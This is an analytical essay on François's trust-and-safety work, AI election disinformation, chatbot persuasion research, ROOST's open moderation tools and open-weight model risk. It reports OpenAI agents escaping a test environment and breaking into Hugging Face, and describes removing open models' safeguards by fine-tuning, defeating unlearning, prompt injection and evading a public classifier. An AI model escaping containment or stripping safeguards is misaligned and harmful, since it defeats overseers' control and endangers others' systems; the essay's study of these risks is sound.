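- Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. This had no detectable effect on turnout, polarisation or views of the candidates.

Simon and Altay see no reason why better fakes would escape these limits. Crude fakes are usually "good enough", because people accept them for the story they support. At François's slop workshop, Renée DiResta similarly observed that a synthetic image and a real photograph taken out of context can serve the same purpose in a campaign. Using AI to tailor messages to individuals doesn't seem to help much either. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that messages written by GPT-4 were persuasive,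 but that targeted messages were no more persuasive than general ones.

Conversation with a chatbot is a different case, and the evidence has changed since Simon and Altay wrote. Two large sets of experiments appeared in December 2025. In *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported testing 19 language models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. Personalisation added little, as Simon and Altay had argued.

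Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for real candidates in a study published in *Nature*. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. Even the 3.9-point shift was several times what researchers usually find for television-style advertisements.

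These results weaken one of the more reassuring ideas in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. Simon and Altay noted early evidence that chatbots persuade by giving people facts, and suggested that they might therefore be more persuasive when they argue for what is true. The *Science* team also found that models were more persuasive when they packed a conversation with factual claims. But the techniques that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so apparently claims only have to sound factual to persuade people.

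The experiments are much weaker evidence about the kind of propaganda now in circulation, because an operation like CopyCop has no way to get sceptical voters into a conversation. The participants were paid and had agreed to one, whereas someone scrolling through a feed can ignore a post. Simon and Altay had already raised this objection to earlier chatbot studies, and cited Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that traditional campaigning is still much easier to scale than persuasion by chatbot.

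AI companies do have an audience, because people already choose to use their chatbots. In a 2025 survey of 46 markets, only about seven percent of people used generative AI for news, so that audience was still small. Chatbots can also mislead users without a propagandist's involvement. The day after François's January 2024 panel, election officials, journalists and researchers met at Columbia to test five leading models on voting questions. They found the answers "often inaccurate, misleading, and even downright harmful". Simon and Altay reply that people hear wrong things from friends all the time and cope. That is fair for a single bad answer, but a chatbot can give the same wrong polling date to voters across a whole state.

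#### Distrust

Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist on François's 2024 panel, worried more that people would disbelieve the truth than that they would believe fakes. AI lets citizens say "Oh, that's probably fake" about anything they don't want to accept. Politicians can use the same excuse, which researchers call the liar's dividend.

Simon and Altay treat this risk as real but unproven. They cite a German experiment in which people who watched a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them it was fake. The study was small, with one short video and no follow-up, so the effect may have worn off within days. There is also limited evidence that politicians gain by dismissing true stories as fabricated. But Simon and Altay argue that people judge a claim by its source and their existing beliefs, and may respond to doubtful content by relying more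 on outlets they trust.

Simon and Altay's own evidence gives some reason to take Angwin's worry more seriously. Altay and Jan Pfänder analysed studies from 40 countries with more than 194,000 participants, and found that people are good at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news. Simon and Altay use this to show that the public isn't gullible, but it also means that extra suspicion makes people even more likely to doubt true news. The sceptics have less direct evidence on this question than on the other three, because distrust would build up over years and most experiments last minutes.

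Simon and Altay add that alarm can itself do this damage by convincing people that they can no longer trust elections. In one survey of eight countries, 84 percent of respondents were already worried about the use of AI to create fake content. The warnings they have heard include those from people like Ressa and François.

### Whether the point about defences survives

Even if the sceptics are right that AI fakes had little effect in 2024, the cuts to safeguards and election teams that François complained about may still matter, depending on why the fakes failed. They may have failed because voters are hard to reach and harder to persuade, or partly because people were working to counter them. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, agreed that the worst predictions had not come true by the middle of that year, but noted that technology companies and lawmakers had tried to "pre-bunk" disinformation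 before the European Parliament elections by warning voters about it in advance. The 2024 elections can't show which explanation is right, because no country held a comparable election without such defences.

The sceptical case also relies on some of those defences. Simon and Altay think AI companies are unlikely to let political actors use their chatbots for targeted persuasion, and they point to Google's decision not to generate answers on certain topics. They also expect fact-checkers and forensic analysts to expose many fakes. These expectations are reasonable as long as companies keep their restrictions and someone pays the fact-checkers. François warned that companies were abandoning this kind of restraint, and the chatbot experiments have since strengthened the case for keeping it. Company restrictions don't bind operators who run their own altered models, as CopyCop's operators apparently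 do.

The Council of Europe study *IA générative et démocratie* (Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reconciling the two positions. It concludes that the impact of generative AI depends on the social, organisational and regulatory setting in which people use it. On that view, the lack of visible disruption from AI in the 2024 elections is weak evidence about a later election with fewer moderators and better models.

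Trust and safety teams also deal with harms that don't depend on whether a fake changes votes. Non-consensual sexual images, mostly of women, make up an estimated 90 percent of all deepfakes, according to the Munich Security Conference, and people increasingly use them to drive women out of politics. These images can hurt their targets without convincing anyone. Even if disinformation persuades few people, that is no reason for a platform to cut the staff who remove them.

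Spain's general election on 29 November 2026 produced evidence for both sides. According to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), a quarter of the disinformation that Spanish fact-checkers debunked was unfounded claims of electoral fraud. AI-generated videos and fake polls targeted candidates of all parties, but fraud was the dominant theme. One in five of nearly 1,200 election videos on TikTok repeated such claims, which surged in the last week of the campaign. Simon and Altay would point out that people can claim an election is rigged without using AI. But the national regulator lacked the powers to press the platforms to act, so the response depended largely on the companies' own staff, in the kind of teams François had said the companies were dismantling.

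## What trust and safety can teach AI governance

François has worked for years on the kind of dependence on platforms that hampered Spain's regulator, and she has extended that concern to AI. She doesn't appear to have published a single list of lessons, but her papers and projects support three: outsiders need the means to report harm and check companies' claims, basic safety tools should be shared, and openness helps safety.

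### Reporting harm and checking companies

Software companies have long run bug bounties, in which they pay outsiders who report security flaws under published rules, and then fix the flaws. François wrote *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (2022) with Josh Kenway and three others for the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased AI. The paper examines whether bounties could also uncover social harms, such as a system that works worse for some groups of people. The people affected often notice such harm before the system's maker does, and a bounty would give them somewhere to take the evidence and some payment for collecting it.

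However, bounties suit security flaws better than social harms. A tester can show that a password check fails, and an engineer can repair it. Bias usually shows up only as a pattern across many people, and the company may deny that the pattern is harmful. Because the company also decides which reports qualify, bounties should work well for problems it is willing to fix and badly for those it profits from.

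Finding patterns requires data, and in a 2021 article with the legal scholar evelyn douek, *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting about Information Operations*, François examined the data that platforms publish. After the Russian interference of 2016, platforms began, largely by choice, to publish reports on the influence operations they had removed. These reports cover only what a company found and chose to disclose, so readers can't tell whether a rise in removals reflects more operations or better detection. François had encountered the same limit in the data that platforms supplied for the Senate inquiry.

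The best argument against fuller disclosure is that operators can learn from it how the platform caught them, and that it can expose the private data of ordinary users. Those risks are a good reason to restrict the most sensitive records to vetted researchers, but not to let the company decide alone what anyone may check.

AI companies now present the same difficulty. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. The company promised a technical report after a review with external advisers and its own safety committee. Hugging Face could examine its own servers, but anyone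 who wanted to know why the models had behaved this way had to wait for OpenAI. A bounty would not have helped, because OpenAI held the missing evidence. The comparison with platform reporting is this report's, not François's.

### Sharing basic safety tools

In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a start-up that scanned other companies' services for abuse and spam. It cut off Smyte's customers 30 minutes after announcing the purchase. One of them was the chat service Discord, which then had to build its own system. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* (2025) told this story to explain why Discord later helped to found ROOST. Engineers who changed jobs kept having to rebuild the same tools, and small companies often couldn't afford to build them.

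In Project Liberty's *A turning point for online safety* (2025), François described the systems behind online safety as among the most "centralized, gate-kept and fragile features of our digital landscape". If a few companies own the tools, one business decision can leave many services unprotected, as happened to Smyte's customers.

ROOST launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Platformer put its initial funding at $27 million, while François, in *Launching ROOST*, gave $28 million. It develops free tools and leaves each service to write its own rules about what users may post. The two main ones do different jobs:

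- Osprey, which Discord donated, helps staff investigate abuse and respond to it. A platform's staff write rules, and the software applies them to events on the service as they happen. It can act on obvious cases and leave ambiguous ones to investigators.
- Coop, which ROOST acquired from a company called Cove, organises human review. It sorts content into queues for moderators and helps them report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

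The best evidence of adoption comes from Bluesky, a social network that grew from about 15 million users in November 2024 to about 39 million in September 2025. In *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*, Chang blamed "brittle tools" for making this growth hard to handle. By early 2026, Osprey was processing more than 45 million events a day at Bluesky, and its first set of automated rules produced over 100,000 enforcement actions daily, according to ROOST. Discord has replaced its original version of Osprey with the open one, and Matrix, a decentralised messaging network, has also begun using it.

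Discord's *How ROOST is advancing online safety* claims that the tools now help protect more than 360 million users. Much of that total is presumably Discord's own users, whom Osprey already covered before ROOST existed. The enforcement figures measure how much the software does but not how often it is right. Bluesky is the stronger example because it adopted a tool it hadn't built and used it at scale within months.

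In *ROOST in Review*, François (2025) wrote that some of the most urgently needed open tools, especially for child safety, were still unavailable. ROOST released the first full version of Coop in June 2026 and promoted it as child safety infrastructure for every platform. A week earlier, it had announced a partnership with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, to build safeguards for young people who use chatbots. According to Mila (2026), general content filters can miss a conversation that gradually encourages self-harm. In such cases, trust and safety tools have to address harm from the product itself rather than from an abusive user.

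#### A classifier that reads the rules

Platforms and AI companies both use safety classifiers, models that label content as breaking or not breaking a rule. Developers train a traditional classifier on thousands of examples that people have labelled as safe or unsafe, not on the text of the rule. When the rule changes, they have to retrain it.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which it had tested and documented with ROOST's help. The model takes a written policy and the content to judge, and returns a decision with its reasoning. A gaming forum could give it a rule against discussing cheats, see which posts it misjudges, and reword the rule the same afternoon. Anyone can download the model, which comes in two sizes.

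OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that both sizes of the model beat the company's much larger GPT-5 model at applying several policies to a text at once. They did slightly worse on ToxicChat, a public test built from chatbot queries. OpenAI also acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the new model is slow and expensive to run on everything users post. OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content to examine more closely. A small platform would need a similar filter in front of the model, or a large computing budget.

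#### What attackers learn

Spammers can read open source code as easily as moderators can. Platformer answered this concern with the usual argument from cybersecurity, where companies had the same worry about tools such as OpenSSL, which encrypts data in transit. In practice, people found and fixed flaws sooner because so many of them inspected the code.

The comparison holds for software flaws, but less well for moderation. Once engineers patch a security hole, knowing about it no longer helps an attacker. But a spammer who learns that a platform flags ten identical posts an hour can send nine, and no patch will stop that. Osprey largely avoids the problem because each platform writes its own rules and can keep them private. The risk is greater with gpt-oss-safeguard, since an attacker can download the same model, guess a platform's policy and rewrite a post until it passes. A platform that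 relied on this model alone would be easier to fool than one that also looked at how accounts behave.

#### Who pays

Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox were founding partners of ROOST, and Roblox was to co-chair its technical advisory committee. François says ROOST is "not a corporate membership organization" and points to its philanthropic backers, including the Knight Foundation and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. She says these backers are addressing a "market failure". Even so, some of the companies that most need outside checks on their safety work are helping to pay for ROOST's tools.

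Funding ROOST gives sponsors little control over tools it has already released. No sponsor can cut off Osprey's users the way Twitter cut off Smyte's. But companies decide what to donate, and may keep back whatever would be most revealing. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* presented gpt-oss-safeguard as a core part of OpenAI's own safety system that the public could now study. OpenAI described it more modestly, as an open version of an approach it uses internally. OpenAI screens its products with a separate tool, Safety Reasoner, which scored better on ToxicChat. When OpenAI later shared safety policies for teenagers through ROOST, it said they did not reflect the full extent of its internal safeguards.

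ROOST therefore helps small platforms more than it helps the public oversee its sponsors. Free software also can't replace the moderation staff that platforms have cut, since people still have to write the rules and review difficult cases.

### Openness as a safety measure

ROOST praised gpt-oss-safeguard as a resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". Such permanence is a clear advantage in a moderation tool, but whether it is one in powerful general models is much more contentious.

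In October 2023, just before Britain's AI Safety Summit, François drafted an open letter with Mark Surman and Ayah Bdeir, both then at Mozilla. The letter called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety. More than 1,800 people signed it, according to Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote*. Mozilla and Columbia then held two meetings in 2024, known as the Columbia Convenings, and the participants produced the proceedings as a group.

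The first, in February, brought together more than 40 people from open source companies, non-profit AI laboratories, universities and civil society to work out what "open" means for AI. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into datasets, code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It also describes the other parts of a working system, from chips and software libraries to the user interface and the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. Documentation, safeguards and licences can apply to any of these parts. Developers can open each part to a different degree, and for most models that people call open source, they release little more than the weights.

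The group concluded that nobody can judge safety from the model alone, because a model lacks context about how people will use its output. If someone asks a model to reword a news report, for example, the result could appear in a real newspaper or a fake one. The surrounding system can supply some of that context, such as through moderation filters.

#### The second convening

More than 45 people met in San Francisco on 19 November 2024 to turn this idea into practical work. Twelve people had spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background paper. People from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and several universities and advocacy groups wrote the proceedings. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) maps the tools that developers can use to make open models safer after training and, separately, the available content filters, and lists what is missing from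 both.

The maps mattered because a company that rents a closed model usually gets some filters with it, while one that downloads an open model often has to add its own. The group found that developers were duplicating one another's tools, which often didn't work together. More seriously, it admitted that few tests covered images, audio or languages other than English, and that defences were weak against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. It also acknowledged that the communities most affected by AI harms had too little say.

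To address those gaps, the research agenda calls for more public participation, filters that can adapt to new risks, shared safety infrastructure, stronger safeguards for agents, and broader lists of harms. ROOST, which launched less than three months later, is an attempt to build that shared infrastructure.

François and colleagues also explained how AI safety differs from trust and safety, which they described using François's ABC framework. AI adds the need to protect users from the system itself, and the system from malicious users. This makes the Hugging Face breach hard to place in the original framework, since the intruder was a company's own product and had no covert sponsor.

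#### What openness offers

Openness partly solves the problem of checking companies, because outsiders can test a downloaded model without its maker's permission. The group noted that some closed services don't show how confident a model is in each answer, so researchers can't calculate standard measures of accuracy.

Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to contain the July 2026 breach after closed American models could not do the job, according to Columbia IGP. But Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* attributed the failure to the Trump administration, which had made the American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities. Giving trusted defenders access to unrestricted versions might have worked just as well, so the incident supports such access more strongly than it supports releasing every model's weights.

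It also set off a lobbying campaign. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, Microsoft led an open letter against premature limits on open models, and 235 companies signed it. Some of them sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on, so their support is weak evidence that the safety argument is right, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

That summer, *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine, published the first convening's framework as an article by François, Yann LeCun and others. It again treats openness as a matter of degree and safety as a property of whole systems. The article doesn't prescribe a correct level of openness, according to Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI*, written by one of the article's co-authors. François does not appear to have commented separately from her co-authors on the dispute that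 followed the breach.

Paris and Rismani object in *When Openness Fails* (2025) that a list of open parts doesn't show whether anyone benefits. A licence may let people modify a model that they can't afford to run. Basdevant and colleagues had already acknowledged the cost of hardware, but their framework describes what a developer releases and can't measure what people manage to do with it.

### Models that nobody can recall

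The strongest case against François's position concerns people who want to cause harm. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) set it out in detail in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models, so it is hard to accuse them of being hostile to openness.

Researchers report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge are not much more robust, and researchers have defeated some of the best with as few as ten unrelated examples. Most users don't need these skills, because once one skilled team has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, anyone can download it. Developers can also weaken safeguards by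 accident when they adapt a model for ordinary purposes.

According to Tse and colleagues' summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by international experts, supports parts of both positions. It says the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. But it also says that tamper-resistant safeguards are promising but so far hard to make robust, and adds that small risks from successive releases can add up.

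This exposes a weakness in the convenings' idea that safety belongs to the whole system. The idea holds for a hospital or a school that wants a safe chatbot, and better filters will help both. But someone planning a cyberattack also builds a system, and leaves the filters out. The safeguards that matter for that user are in the model's weights, and attackers know how to remove them. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess an open model by the most harmful version a capable attacker could make of it.

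They don't conclude that developers should stop releasing weights. A model that adds little to what attackers can already get poses little extra risk, and customers can sometimes train away the safeguards on closed models too. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to last longer than other defences, because attackers can't easily restore knowledge the model never had, though they can still supply it in a prompt. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, first to vetted security partners and then more widely, and published the weights only after safety tests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. Staged release seems the most sensible compromise, although it helps only if the developer finds the danger before the last stage.

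Meta's history shows that the comparison between AI developers and platforms fails when people can run a model on their own servers. In 2018, as the owner of Facebook, Meta could delete the Internet Research Agency's pages and cut the operators off from their followers. They could open new accounts but had to build a following again. As the maker of Llama 3, Meta can't do the same to CopyCop, which apparently runs altered copies of the model on its own servers. Meta can't close an account, see what the operators generate or make them install a safer version. The maker of a closed model can close accounts, see what customers generate and change the model for all of them at once.

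Investigators also lose evidence when people use downloaded models, because the maker doesn't get the account records or the patterns across accounts that François's framework relies on. An influence operation still has to publish somewhere, so social media platforms can look for it with the staff and tools they already use against trolls. But someone who uses a downloaded model to plan an attack or write malicious code may never post anything for a platform's trust and safety team to find.
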